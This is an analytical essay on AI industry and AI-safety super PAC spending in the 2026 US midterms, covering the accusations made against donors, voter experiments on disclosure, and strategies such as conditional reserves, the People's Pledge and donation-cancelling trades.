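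Either way, the industry was trying to win over voters who disliked data centers, and Public First had done little to create their opposition. Some safety groups, including Tomorrow Together, had campaigned on the issue, but $6.5 million accounts for only a small part of a backlash that reached dozens of cities.

NDTV Profit also links growing public concern about AI to a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks. These attacks may have made AI money less welcome in close fall races, but they are a weaker explanation for anything earlier. AI was also not yet a priority for most voters at the time of the New York primary. In a Blue Rose Research survey reported by Fortune that month, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues, although it had gained more in importance than any other.

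Employee pressure best explains why the Brockmans did not make a second gift of $25 million, but it does not explain why Leading the Future's general-election effort was small. The group finished with about $20 million unspent, and the second gift would probably have raised that to about $45 million.

The low value of general-election money and the anger over data centers explain most of the retreat, and neither depends on how much safety-aligned donors spent. The best evidence that safety spending provoked the industry is the $7 million that Leading the Future added in New York, but the group was already planning to fight Bores before Public First arrived.

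The industry's direct spending on candidates fell between April and November, when Public First's money was growing fastest and Leading the Future had cash to spare. If safety spending reliably provoked a larger response from the industry, some sign of it should have appeared in those months. Still, one election cycle can't rule out a larger effect. Without Public First, Leading the Future might have spent less on primaries in general, and it might have stopped opposing Bores once he seemed beaten.

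### Preparing for 2028

Sam Altman's statements show how quickly the industry's mood changed. In June, when defending his side's donors, he talked about being able to "fight back." His side had moved first with Leading the Future, so the phrase misdescribes how the group began, but it may be more accurate as a prediction. Donors who believe a rival company started the fight are likely to give more the next time that company's allies spend. By October, however, Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

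His company's president had stopped giving by then, but Leading the Future plans to spend in the 2028 campaign. Estimates of its remaining cash range from just over $20 million (WIRED) to $30 million (iXBT's *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США*, a Russian account of a Public First memo). Both could be right if the lower figure covers only the main committee. That committee had $23.82 million in mid-October, while the whole network reported $34 million shortly before the election.

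Even the higher figure is less than the network had at the start of 2026. A single gift from a16z could replace what the network spent, so the balance is a better guide to how much money it could start the next campaign with than to how much it will eventually spend.

In the memo, Public First calls Leading the Future's midterm results a serious failure but warns that the industry's political campaign isn't over. In 2027, Public First plans to seek federal AI laws that leave states free to write their own, support candidates who favor AI safety, and oppose the industry's political campaigns. In 2028, it wants AI to be a leading issue in races from president to state legislature, including governor and attorney general.

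This program is much larger than the one Leading the Future faced in 2026, when Public First backed 17 candidates for Congress. It also extends into state elections, where Meta has its own super PACs and has so far had little reason to coordinate with Leading the Future. If safety spending draws in companies that mostly stayed out of the last contest, state races are a likely place for that to happen.

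Other groups on the safety side are preparing too. Guardrails Alliance has said it will oppose candidates the AI industry supports. In November, Tomorrow Together announced a research program on how Democrats should talk to voters about AI, with an initial budget of $1.1 million.

The Democratic National Committee has made outside spending less attractive in its next presidential primary. According to Libnanews, a rule it presented in November requires candidates who want to take part in official debates to pledge to denounce super PAC and 501(c)(4) ads that support a Democratic candidate or attack one of that candidate's rivals. The rule can't stop anyone from buying these ads, and it doesn't apply to ads that discuss only an issue or target only a Republican.

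The rule applies equally to safety-aligned donors and the industry. Either network could avoid it by buying issue ads through its nonprofit, as Build American AI did in Ohio. Less of the spending would then appear in FEC records, so it would be harder for each side to judge how much the other was spending and whether it needed to respond.

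## How opponents turn visible spending into an argument

A side that can't match its rival's spending can make that spending a campaign issue. If voters or officials turn against a cause because of who funds it, spending by safety-aligned donors could hurt their cause even if the industry spends nothing in response.

### Three accusations

Opponents of a well-funded campaign usually say that outsiders are buying the seat, that the donors are hiding, or that the donors will profit from the rules they want. Each accusation depends on different information.

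| Accusation | What an opponent needs to know | Effect of naming the donors |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders are buying the seat | How much the group has spent | Usually makes it stronger |
| The donors are hiding | That the group won't name its donors | Ends it |
| The donors profit from the rules they want | Who gave, and what they own | Makes it possible |

No choice about disclosure avoids all three. Suppose the founder of a chip company gives $5 million to a super PAC in her own name. Opponents can put her name and the sum in an ad and estimate what her shares would gain. If she gives through a 501(c)(4), they can't do that, but they can ask what the group is hiding and suggest an answer.

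Public First Action named one large donor, Anthropic, and kept most of the others private. Reporters then attributed most of its spending to Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times described the committee that spent more than $950,000 on Representative Celeste Maloy's primary in Utah as backed by Anthropic, and Citation Needed describes the company as the network's chief funder. Anthropic says its gifts may not be used in elections. If so, the company's money didn't pay for those ads, although its employees' gifts may have. Public First can't easily correct the impression without naming the donors who did pay for them.

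### The accusations against safety-aligned donors

Critics were using the safety side's spending as an argument against it before it had a large super PAC in the 2026 elections. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices through the Horizon Institute. Some of his sources worried that the fellows would steer Congress toward distant catastrophes and toward licensing rules that would favor the leading AI companies. A second article, in February 2024, described "AI doomsayers funded by billionaires" who had begun to lobby.

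Bordelon also reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping fund AI fellows in Congress through a different program. So reporters were examining both sides' money, and a few million dollars for fellowships was enough to attract their attention.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and a venture capitalist, made the best-known version of the profit accusation in October 2025, four months before Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action. After Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that month about his fears of advanced AI, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state AI bills.

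Leading the Future and its donors have concentrated on Alex Bores and his RAISE Act. According to Common Dreams, the network's Democratic committee called his legislation "ideological and politically motivated." Joe Lonsdale, one of its donors, said a "random legislator" wanted to "harass and slow us down, and make us lose to China." An early ad warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules," according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

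Other ads attacked Bores's donors. In 2022, a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto executive later convicted of fraud, spent $100,000 to help Bores win his seat in the state Assembly. Leading the Future brought this up in its 2026 ads, one of which included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The industry's network was using past spending by a donor from the AI safety side against Bores, and the line works only on voters who already want AI made safe.

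Bores's case suggests that visible money can hurt a candidate long after a donor has spent it. Bankman-Fried's $100,000 was small compared with the millions that the networks later spent on Bores, but it gave Bores's opponents a famous name to use against him.

Criticism of hidden donors has come more from the left. The Intercept's fundraising appeal, *We have a plan to expose the dark-money tricks upending our elections*, calls Public First's Democratic committee a "front group" for Anthropic. It says that $1.3 million of AI money "almost surely decided" a North Carolina primary that challenger Nida Allam lost by just over 1,000 votes. The ads may have changed the result of a race that close, but other factors may have too.

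The name Jobs and Democracy PAC makes the committee easier to criticize. The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?* (2026) warns about groups that claim to support innocuous causes such as "jobs" and "democracy." Another Intercept piece, *AIPAC, AI, crypto and gambling are hiding their big election spends* (2026), describes how groups set up short-lived super PACs to pass money along so that donors' names miss the reporting deadlines.

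Some donors have honest reasons to want anonymity. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, has said that its donors include employees of OpenAI and Google, who could suffer at work if their names appeared. For others, as Eric Neyman has warned, political gifts could damage careers in government. But fear of an employer is a weaker excuse for a donor who gives $10 million than for one who gives $10,000. And a network that asks AI companies to be open about their safety practices will look inconsistent when it conceals who pays for its ads.

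### Whether the capture charge fits the rules

Regulatory capture normally means that an industry controls the agency that regulates it. Sacks used the term slightly differently, to mean that Anthropic wants rules because they will hurt its competitors. If he is right, the rules Anthropic supports should burden those competitors more than they burden Anthropic.

California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, doesn't fit this argument well. Its main duties apply only to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this point when he answered Sacks a week later, and added that startups are among the company's most important customers. New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, is mainly about transparency. Anthropic had published a safety policy before either law existed, so complying costs it less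 than it would a company starting from nothing. But having to write a safety plan won't make any company that can afford to train one of the largest models leave the market.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047, California's stricter bill of 2024, also counts against the charge. The company asked legislators to weaken the bill's enforcement, and it waited until they had amended the bill to say that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. This suggests that Anthropic expected the rules to hurt it too.

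If the main effect of rules like these is to keep newcomers out, other large developers should want them too. But OpenAI's president and Meta both paid for campaigns against state AI rules, so they evidently expected the rules to hurt them more than any protection from startups would help them.

The charge is more plausible for the stronger powers that Anthropic requested in July 2026, which would let governments slow or block the release of a dangerous model. A delay of a few months could decide which company leads the market, and a company with many safety evaluators might pass a review faster than its rivals. These powers would be hardest on developers who publish their models' weights (the numbers needed to run a model), because they can't withdraw a model once people have copied it. Anthropic keeps its models' weights private and sells access, so it would gain if free competitors disappeared.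 It would also gain from the chip export controls that Public First Action supports, because they slow Chinese developers.

But a government could use the same powers against Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful model, which forced the company to restrict access for everyone. A company on bad terms with the administration takes a risk when it asks to give officials more power over releases.

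So the transparency laws give little support to Sacks's charge, while the release powers and export controls could serve Anthropic's business as well as its stated aims. None of this reveals the company's motives. The same test is at least as unfavorable to Leading the Future, because its largest donor, a16z, owns part of OpenAI and wants a federal law that would spare AI companies the cost of state rules. The accusation still hurts Anthropic more, because Anthropic says it supports regulation for the public's sake, while few people are surprised when a venture capital firm wants less regulation.

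### Bores and the "AI oligarchs"

Bores cited the money spent against him as a reason to elect him, and his allies claimed early on that this was working. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* quotes Carson as saying that nearly $2 million of attacks had left Bores "leading the primary." Leading the Future's poll put Bores at 11 percent and Jack Schlossberg at 23 percent, and a poll for George Conway, another candidate, had roughly similar figures. All three sources had a stake in the race, but there was little evidence at that point that the attacks had put Bores ahead.

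Public First's ads for Bores presented his bill as a fight with the industry. One said that he had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written the RAISE Act to "hold big tech accountable." When he lost, Bores blamed "a handful of oligarchs" who, he said, had spent over $10 million to make an example of him. Leading the Future's filings show about $8 million in spending. He said they had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" and had failed.

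Three groups spent about $18 million supporting Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Public First spent $13.2 million, and WYSU reports that a super PAC launched by Chris Larsen, a billionaire crypto investor, spent $3.3 million. The third group, Dream NYC, spent more than $1.7 million. According to the Los Angeles Times, its largest backers were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety.

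A Manhattan Democrat who objected to billionaires' money therefore had reason to distrust both campaigns. Such a voter could still support strict AI rules by choosing the eventual winner, Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. No poll shows that voters reasoned this way, but an accusation about money may not help the candidate who makes it, especially if voters have a third choice.

Activists have mostly aimed the accusation of buying candidates at the AI industry. The progressive group Demand Progress set up a website, AI Money Watch, to show voters "which candidates the biggest AI Super PAC is buying." The site tracks Leading the Future's spending but not Public First's.

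### "Data Center Darline"

The buying accusation was most effective when opponents could connect it to something voters already disliked, as they did with data centers in South Carolina's Senate race. The website *Data Center Darline* (2026), which links to Democrat Annie Andrews's campaign, opened with a quote from Republican Senator Darline Graham, "I just said I'm for data centers." Under the heading "Follow the money," it said that a pro-AI super PAC had spent over $1.1 million on her and named Greg Brockman and the founders of a16z as donors.

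Leading the Future's committees had spent $4.8 million on Graham by the end of the race. They apparently spent most of it after the site had published its figure, so their effort to protect Graham from the attack also gave Andrews more evidence for it.

Government That Works PAC paid for another ad, which said that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign," according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*, which relays a Newsweek report. Financial Express describes this PAC as dark money too, so it was attacking another group's visible donors while its own were harder to identify.

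Graham lost, but the slogan is only one possible reason. The Daily Beast's *Trump Makes Desperate Bid to Drag Darline Graham to Victory* reports that she had never run for office and that critics had accused her of nepotism because the governor had appointed her to her late brother's seat at Trump's urging. Egger's *Politicians Suddenly Notice Everybody Hates Data Centers* says she had also frozen on a debate question about Taiwan. Andrews campaigned largely on the cost of living.

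Republicans used the same attack. In the race for governor of Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany's ads called his Democratic opponent "Data Center David Crowley" and said data center builders were funding Crowley's campaign. The ads ended with the line "Big Tech wins. Wisconsin pays." Popular Information's *Trump praises data centers* found that an arm of Trump's super PAC had sent voters a mailer accusing Jamie Ager, a North Carolina Democrat, of being open to large data centers. Ager had in fact called for a short moratorium on them.

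The research firm Sensor Tower counted five political ad campaigns that mentioned data centers in June and about 20 in September, according to Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms*. The count relies on keywords and probably misses many local ads. The Ager mailer suggests that a candidate who turns down AI money, or never receives any, can still face the accusation.

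### Experiments on telling voters who paid

These races can't show whether voters respond to information about donors, because many other things could have affected the results. Researchers have tested this more directly by showing people the same ad and randomly varying what they learn about its sponsor.

Much of this research followed the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which led to super PACs. In *Assessing Accountability in a Post-Citizens United Era* (2012), Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov found that an attack ad helped its side more when the sponsor was an unknown independent group than when it was a candidate. Viewers punished candidates for attacking an opponent, but there was less backlash when the sponsor was an unknown group.

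In three experiments reported in *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed participants the same negative ad, changing only its sponsor. Candidates benefited when a party attacked for them, and benefited more when an outside group did. The most likely explanation was that many voters didn't connect the ad with the candidate it helped.

In an earlier experiment, *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky showed people a group's attack ad and varied the amount and format of the information they gave about the group's donors. People who saw the donor information supported the attacked candidate more than people who didn't, though the effect seemed to depend on how the information was presented.

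Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler compared ads by candidates with ads by unknown groups in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015). Again the unknown group's attack worked better. Telling people about the group's donors made the two ads about equally effective. It didn't matter much whether the group had many small donors or a few large ones.

These results suggest that revealing a group's donors makes its ads less effective but not useless. They also give safety-aligned donors little reason to expect that voters will judge their spending less harshly because it is smaller or comes from more people. But none of the experiments included a donor from an industry as unpopular as AI, or a message that the donor would profit from the policy at stake, and either could produce a stronger reaction.

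The effect in a real election is probably smaller, because most voters never learn who paid. In a Politico poll published in May 2026, only 9 percent of Americans had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48 percent for the National Rifle Association, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). If an ad's sponsor would lose four votes in every 100 when all voters knew about the donors, it would lose fewer than four in 1,000 when only 9 percent knew. A larger share of voters would know in a heavily covered race like the one in Manhattan. Because the loss depends on how many voters know, a candidate under attack has a reason to spend time telling people who is behind the ads.

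### What polls found about AI money

Polls in 2026 found strong hostility to AI money, but in most of them the questions covered the donors and their policies together. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) describes the Politico survey of 2,035 adults. Public First, an independent firm that shares its name with the super PAC network, conducted the survey online in April. Respondents were much less likely to choose a candidate backed by a group that wants looser AI rules than one backed by a group that wants stricter rules. Because both hypothetical candidates had a group's backing, the comparison can't separate dislike of the money from dislike of the position.

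In a second poll, Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group for strong AI rules, asked more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio about the money itself. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that about three-quarters would count money from super PACs tied to AI companies or executives against a candidate. About 85 percent were concerned about AI companies and executives spending money to influence the midterms, and 72 percent were concerned about such spending by AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby.

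Guardrails Action used the poll to warn candidates against taking the industry's support. But the poll's wording also describes Public First, whose super PACs took $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive. If these voters had known about the support, a Democrat backed by Public First would have had the same problem with them as one backed by Leading the Future.

AI safety policy polls better than the political spending that supports it. Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac University they would be more likely to support a candidate who favors stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). A candidate who favors such guardrails therefore has a popular policy but, if Public First helps, an unpopular kind of supporter.

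All of these figures probably overstate the effect on votes. A respondent can easily say that AI money would make them less likely to support a candidate, and the question doesn't include the candidate's party or opponent. Most of Leading the Future's candidates won, which couldn't have happened, even in safe seats, if three-quarters of voters really abandoned candidates with AI money.

Objections to money in politics go well beyond AI. Antena 3's *Republicanii și democrații sunt de acord asupra unei mari probleme electorale*, a Romanian report on another Politico poll, says that 72 percent of Americans think there is too much money in politics and 39 percent think money can buy an election result. Three-quarters of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 thought billionaires had too much influence, compared with 55 percent of Trump voters. Accusing a group of trying to buy an election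 should therefore work better in a Democratic primary than in a Republican one.

### Why the ads rarely mentioned AI

The Los Angeles Times found that both networks had largely avoided the subject of AI in their ads, so voters had few chances to connect the ads with it. An ad in Oregon praised Representative Val Hoyle for standing up to big pharma and fighting for local jobs. In Utah, an ad for Maloy quoted Trump saying, "Celeste Maloy will never let you down."

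The AI industry has an obvious reason to avoid campaigning on AI. Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, quoted by Common Dreams, argues that political committees for unpopular causes avoid saying what they want and attack their opponents on unrelated issues. He cites the crypto industry's campaign against Sherrod Brown as an example.

Public First's position on AI is popular, but few voters chose a candidate because of AI in the first half of 2026. That is probably why its ads focus on other subjects. An ad about drug prices or Trump's endorsement probably wins more votes in a primary, and the network still gets a grateful member of Congress. But when the campaign began, Public First Action told Axios that it wanted AI to become a standard campaign topic and not an afterthought, according to *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

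Generic ads may win seats, but they weaken any claim to speak for the public. Stan reports that after the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." But a voter who chose Maloy because of Trump's endorsement expressed no opinion about AI regulation, and the same problem applies to Leading the Future's winners. Polls and candidates who talked about AI themselves provide better evidence that the public wants stricter rules, and most of that evidence didn't depend on either network's money.

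The ads also make the accusation of hiding easier to believe. When a reporter reveals that an AI company's allies paid for an ad about big pharma, voters may wonder why the ad didn't mention AI. Public First could avoid that question by campaigning on the policy it wants, as it did for Bores. The industry has less freedom to do so. When its nonprofit, Build American AI, openly defended data centers, it had to argue against majority opinion. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) quotes one of the group's social media posts as insisting that "Data centers are not evil." In an Ohio ad quoted by Truthdig, the group promised that the future wouldn't be built by "politicians or special interests," although it represents an industry and doesn't name its donors.

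### Which side pays more

Visible spending hurts the industry more among voters. Its policies are less popular, and opponents can quickly explain what is wrong with its money by calling its donors "Big Tech". That accusation also helped its opponents raise money after the attacks on Bores. But voters' hostility may lead the industry to spend more. Jason Thielman, who used to run the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, told Politico that the AI industry had to keep investing "very aggressively" because public opinion was mixed. The contest model also suggests that the industry would spend more.

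Attacks over political spending probably hurt the safety side more than the industry among officials and journalists. Sacks's charge gave Republicans a reason to reject Anthropic's proposals without discussing the risks behind them, and Anthropic needs Republican votes in the Senate. Hidden donors also account for a larger share of election spending on the safety side than on the industry side. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), which is mostly about the industry's failures, says that the side calling for tougher rules has "its own transparency problem."

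Safety-aligned donors would face some of this criticism even if they stayed out of elections. Politico criticized their fellowships in 2023, and Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in response to an essay. Election spending also exposes them to the accusation that they are buying seats, and it makes hidden donors more newsworthy.

The larger risk for safety groups such as Public First is that voters and politicians will stop distinguishing their money from Leading the Future's. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and supports strict AI rules, has asked Democrats to reject money from AI billionaires and predicted that it will become as toxic as AIPAC's. If Democrats applied that rule broadly, their candidates would have to refuse help from Anthropic's founders as well as from a16z. Leading the Future could then turn to Republicans, but Public First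 would lose access to many of the politicians most likely to vote for the laws it wants.

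## Ways to spend that limit the reply

If voters and politicians come to see all AI political money as the same, safety-aligned donors have another reason to want both sides to spend less. They can change how much the industry gains from additional spending, even though they can't make it cut back.

### Money held back unless the other side attacks

A donor can promise that they will spend on a candidate only if the industry attacks that candidate. In Tullock's contest, a promise to match the industry's money is an especially strong deterrent to industry spending. If safety-aligned donors will match every dollar in a race, the industry supplies half of the total whether it spends $1 or $50 million, so it has no reason to spend more than $1.

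A real reserve is limited, and a small one may not deter the industry from spending. Suppose the stakes are $400 million for the industry and $100 million for the safety side, as in the earlier invented example, and each side has a 50 percent chance of winning if neither spends. Staying out is then worth $200 million to the industry. If the safety side can match only the first $20 million, the industry does better by spending $69 million, which gives it a 78 percent chance of winning and an average net gain of $241 million. The reserve has to reach about $34 million before the industry prefers to stay out.

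Even a reserve works only if the industry believes the promise to spend it. If the industry decided to fight a $34 million reserve, it would spend about $83 million. The safety side's best reply to that is only about $8 million, so it would want to break its promise and keep the other $26 million, and the industry can work this out in advance. To be believed, donors would have to give up control of the money, for example by handing it to a trustee who must release it once the industry's reported spending passes a published figure.

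Donors would also have to announce the reserve. In *AO 2015-08* (2015), an opinion about a donation website, the FEC treated a pledge as a "conditional promise" rather than a contribution. If the same reasoning applies to super PACs, a reserve that was only pledged would not appear in any filing until the donors paid.

Neither AI network is known to have made such a promise. Guardrails Alliance came closest after the election, when it said it would oppose candidates backed by the AI industry, according to UA.News. But that punishes candidates for help they may not have wanted and can't legally have arranged. In New York, Public First did respond to an attack by spending more than the attacker. But this could not have discouraged Leading the Future, because nobody had announced beforehand that attacking Alex Bores would bring in $13 million for him.

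A conditional promise can also sound like a threat. HR NEWS called the industry's original pitch "simple and a little menacing." Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, said its message to lawmakers was "Be afraid." Opponents could describe a safety reserve in the same words. Donors can make that harder by paying only for ads that support the attacked candidate. They should also match the amount spent on the attack instead of promising a fixed sum. With a fixed sum, the industry could draw $10 million of safety money into an unimportant race by buying $200,000 of ads there.

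### Late money and quiet money

A side that spends late leaves its rival little time to respond. *Contracting Around Citizens United* (Sitaraman 2014) explains that advertising time becomes scarce and expensive toward the end of a campaign, until a new spender can't buy enough to make a difference. Ganesh Sitaraman is a law professor who was policy director for Elizabeth Warren's 2012 Senate campaign.

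The shortage affects the late spender too, so a group that plans to advertise in the last week has to reserve time well in advance. Its opponents will probably find out, because television stations keep public logs of their ad sales and their sales representatives usually tell campaigns what other groups have bought.

Quiet spending is easiest early in the campaign. In the last 60 days before a general election, or 30 before a primary, a group that spends more than $10,000 on broadcast ads naming a candidate must report them to the FEC by the end of the next day. Before then, it can run ads that praise or criticize a candidate without reporting them, as long as they don't tell people how to vote. Mail and online ads are also harder for opponents to spot than television ads.

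Recent FEC decisions have opened other gaps. According to Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025), one decision lets super PACs buy election ads without promptly reporting them, and another lets very wealthy donors give through living trusts without disclosing their involvement.

The contest model gives a rough value for secrecy. In the earlier example, the safety side raised its spending from $16 million to $30 million, and the industry's reply held the safety side's chance of winning to 27 percent. If the industry hadn't noticed the increase and had stayed at $64 million, that chance would have been 32 percent. The difference is worth about $4.5 million to a side with a $100 million stake. But secrecy probably works only once, because the industry will allow for hidden money in its next budget.

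Spending through intermediaries can be exposed at a bad time. On October 29, five days before the election, Sledge reported that Leading the Future had made payments through new Delaware corporations. A similar story about safety-aligned donors would probably do more damage, because those donors ask AI companies to be open.

The industry also tried late spending in the South Carolina Senate race. In mid-September, Leading the Future announced that it would put $2 million into several Republican Senate campaigns, including the one in South Carolina. Its Republican committee, American Mission, spent over $2 million on that race alone. In the final weeks it was joined by Building the Future, a new super PAC that Miller and colleagues describe as closely linked to the network, and the two committees together spent $4.8 million. Public First did not reply, though it had already left nearly all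 such races. The Democratic campaign didn't need to match the money, because it was already using the industry's ads as an argument against the Republican.

### Many donors or one

In 2025, while the industry was collecting $25 million checks, some supporters of AI safety asked individuals to give directly to candidates. Thing of Things' *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025) recommended Bores and Scott Wiener. It advised giving before the end of the year, because much of the value of an early donation comes from showing that a candidate is the frontrunner.

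A dollar given to a campaign generally does more than a dollar given to an outside group, because the campaign knows its own strategy and the group can't legally coordinate with it. But small gifts can't easily match what the networks spend. Public First spent $13.2 million on Bores. Replacing that money would take 2,640 donors even if each gave his campaign $5,000, which is more than one person may give for a single election.

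There is little reason to think the industry would spend less in reply to many gifts than to one gift of the same total. In the contest model, the reply depends on the total. Opponents have used Sam Bankman-Fried's name in ads, and spreading the money among many donors would deny them a famous name. But campaigns must disclose the employers of all but their smallest donors, and a list of several hundred AI company employees would interest reporters too. In experiments on ads, voters reacted about equally to many small donors and a few large ones.

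Having many donors makes a campaign less dependent on one person's decisions, but it also makes negotiation difficult. A single donor who has given $25 million can offer to withhold the next $25 million if the other side does the same, but nobody can make that offer on behalf of 2,640 donors.

### Rules that some AI companies accept

Safety-aligned donors can also lower the industry's stake by asking for rules that cost it less. Suppose a milder rule cuts the industry's stake from $400 million to $200 million, but reduces the rule's value to the safety side only from $100 million to $80 million. If both sides choose their spending at the same time, the industry spends about $41 million instead of $64 million, and the safety side's chance of winning rises from 20 to 29 percent. But if the milder rule were worth less than about two-thirds as much to the safety side as the strict one, the safety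 side would do better to fight for the strict one.

The total stake also falls if some companies accept the rule and stop paying to fight it. Companies already have a reason to let others pay for their shared political work, and a rule they find acceptable gives them another reason.

OpenAI is the obvious company to try this with. It supported federal safety legislation in September 2026, and in October Business Standard described its executives as stepping up their calls for such rules. By then, Greg Brockman had signed President Trump's voluntary agreement, promising to work with "independent auditors." A law requiring audits would add penalties to something OpenAI has already said it will do.

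The objection is that a company will support only rules too weak to change its behavior. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is," while funding a super PAC that opposes candidates who want it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said his group also wanted a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework." When both sides use the same words, a company's support for federal legislation is weak evidence of which legislation it would accept.

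If safety-aligned donors accepted a weak federal law that preempted California's and New York's laws, they could end up with less regulation than they have now. Build American AI has run ads asking Congress to replace separate state laws with a national standard. To avoid weakening regulation, a compromise would have to impose duties that companies don't already meet and let states go further, at least until the federal rules were as strict as theirs.

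A real split in the industry should also change its political spending. Leading the Future kept spending after OpenAI announced its support. Brockman had stopped giving months earlier, so his decision isn't evidence that the prospect of acceptable rules divides the industry's donors.

### The People's Pledge

Candidates have sometimes tried to limit outside money by agreement. In January 2012, Republican Senator Scott Brown of Massachusetts and his Democratic challenger, Elizabeth Warren, signed what became known as the People's Pledge. Outside groups had already spent millions of dollars on the race, including $1.12 million that one conservative group spent attacking Warren.

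The two candidates couldn't fine these groups, so they agreed that their own campaigns would pay a penalty. If an outside group ran a broadcast, cable, satellite or online ad that helped one candidate, that candidate's campaign had to give half the cost of the ad to a charity of the opponent's choice. It had three days to pay after learning who had bought the ad and for how much. A group that wanted Brown to win would therefore cost his campaign money by advertising for him.

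Brown's campaign paid twice, both times in March 2012. It paid $327 over a small committee's online ads and almost $35,000 over ads by the American Petroleum Institute supporting his position on oil taxes. His campaign argued that the pledge didn't cover issue ads, but it paid after Warren's campaign objected in public. No other group bought ads covered by the pledge. A conservative group paid for recorded phone calls against Warren, which the pledge didn't mention.

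Outside groups accounted for 9 percent of all spending in the race. Their share was 62 percent in Virginia, 47 percent in Ohio and 64 percent in Wisconsin, which also had expensive Senate races that year. The figures come from Common Cause Massachusetts, which supports such agreements and whose director called the pledge "incredibly effective," according to GBH's *Markey Calls for People's Pledge, Gomez Balks* (2013). A comparison of four races can't rule out other causes, but the gap is large. Even with the pledge, the candidates raised so much themselves that the race cost $77 million, more than any Senate race up to then.

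A campaign could still gain from outside ads after paying the penalty. Suppose it has $2 million for ads and an outside group spends another $1 million to help it. The campaign pays a $500,000 penalty, which leaves $2.5 million of ads in its favor, more than it could have bought alone. Sitaraman suggests that a penalty of 100 percent would remove this gain. But it would also make it easier for a hostile group to drain a campaign's funds with ads that only appear to help, such as one thanking a candidate for an unpopular vote.

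Few candidates have signed such a pledge since. A deal is most likely when both campaigns can raise enough money themselves and each fears that the other will get more outside help. In 2013 Gabriel Gomez, the Republican candidate in the next Massachusetts Senate race, declined to sign, and outside spenders paid for many negative ads, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race*. A year later, Senator Mitch McConnell's campaign accused his opponent of being willing to "barter our First Amendment rights away," according to WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014).

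After losing to Warren, Brown himself declined to sign the pledge when he ran for the Senate in New Hampshire, according to Public Citizen's *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest*. Even before the vote in Massachusetts, *Outside money ban in Massachusetts Senate race is working* (Hartman and Moody, 2012) reported that consultants were asking whether the pledge had been an electoral disadvantage.

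Copying the pledge would be hardest in primaries, where the AI networks spent most of their money. If a group attacks one of five candidates, it isn't clear which of the other four should pay. Five Massachusetts Democrats who faced this problem in a 2013 House primary agreed that any candidate the attacking group had endorsed would pay. If the group had endorsed nobody, the other candidates only had to post a notice on their websites for 24 hours. Under those terms, a group that endorsed none of Bores's rivals could spend $8 million against a candidate like him, and the rivals would pay nothing.

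### Canceling opposed donations

Donors could also make a deal with each other instead of leaving it to candidates. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines two coworkers who are each about to give $1,000, one to a gun rights charity and the other to a gun control charity. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so if both think well of Oxfam, they may each prefer to agree to send the $2,000 there instead. Ord calls this a moral trade because the parties' different moral views make it possible.

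The trade can work even if each coworker thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other side does. Each then values the two political gifts together the same as $500 for their own cause. They should still prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as at their preferred political charity.

The company Repledge tried to offer this service for the 2012 presidential election. People would pledge money to a candidate and name a charity, and the website would cancel equal amounts pledged to the two sides and send that money to the charities. A draft opinion from the FEC (2012) concluded that the plan would break a ban on corporations helping to arrange contributions. The commissioners split 3 to 3 and issued no opinion, because that requires four votes (FEC, *Advisory opinion request 2012-08*, 2012). Repledge took its site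 down before anyone could trade.

In November 2015, the FEC approved a new version for the 2016 presidential nominees. In its example, supporters pledge $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the other. Charities receive $1,400 ($700 from each side), the first candidate receives the remaining $300, and the second receives nothing.

The second candidate's supporters might object to that result, because they had supplied 41 percent of the money and now supply none. In Tullock's contest, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the money, so canceling equal amounts always helps the side that planned to spend more. Cutting both sides by the same percentage leaves their chances unchanged. For the two AI networks, the results depend on whose count of their 2026 totals is used.

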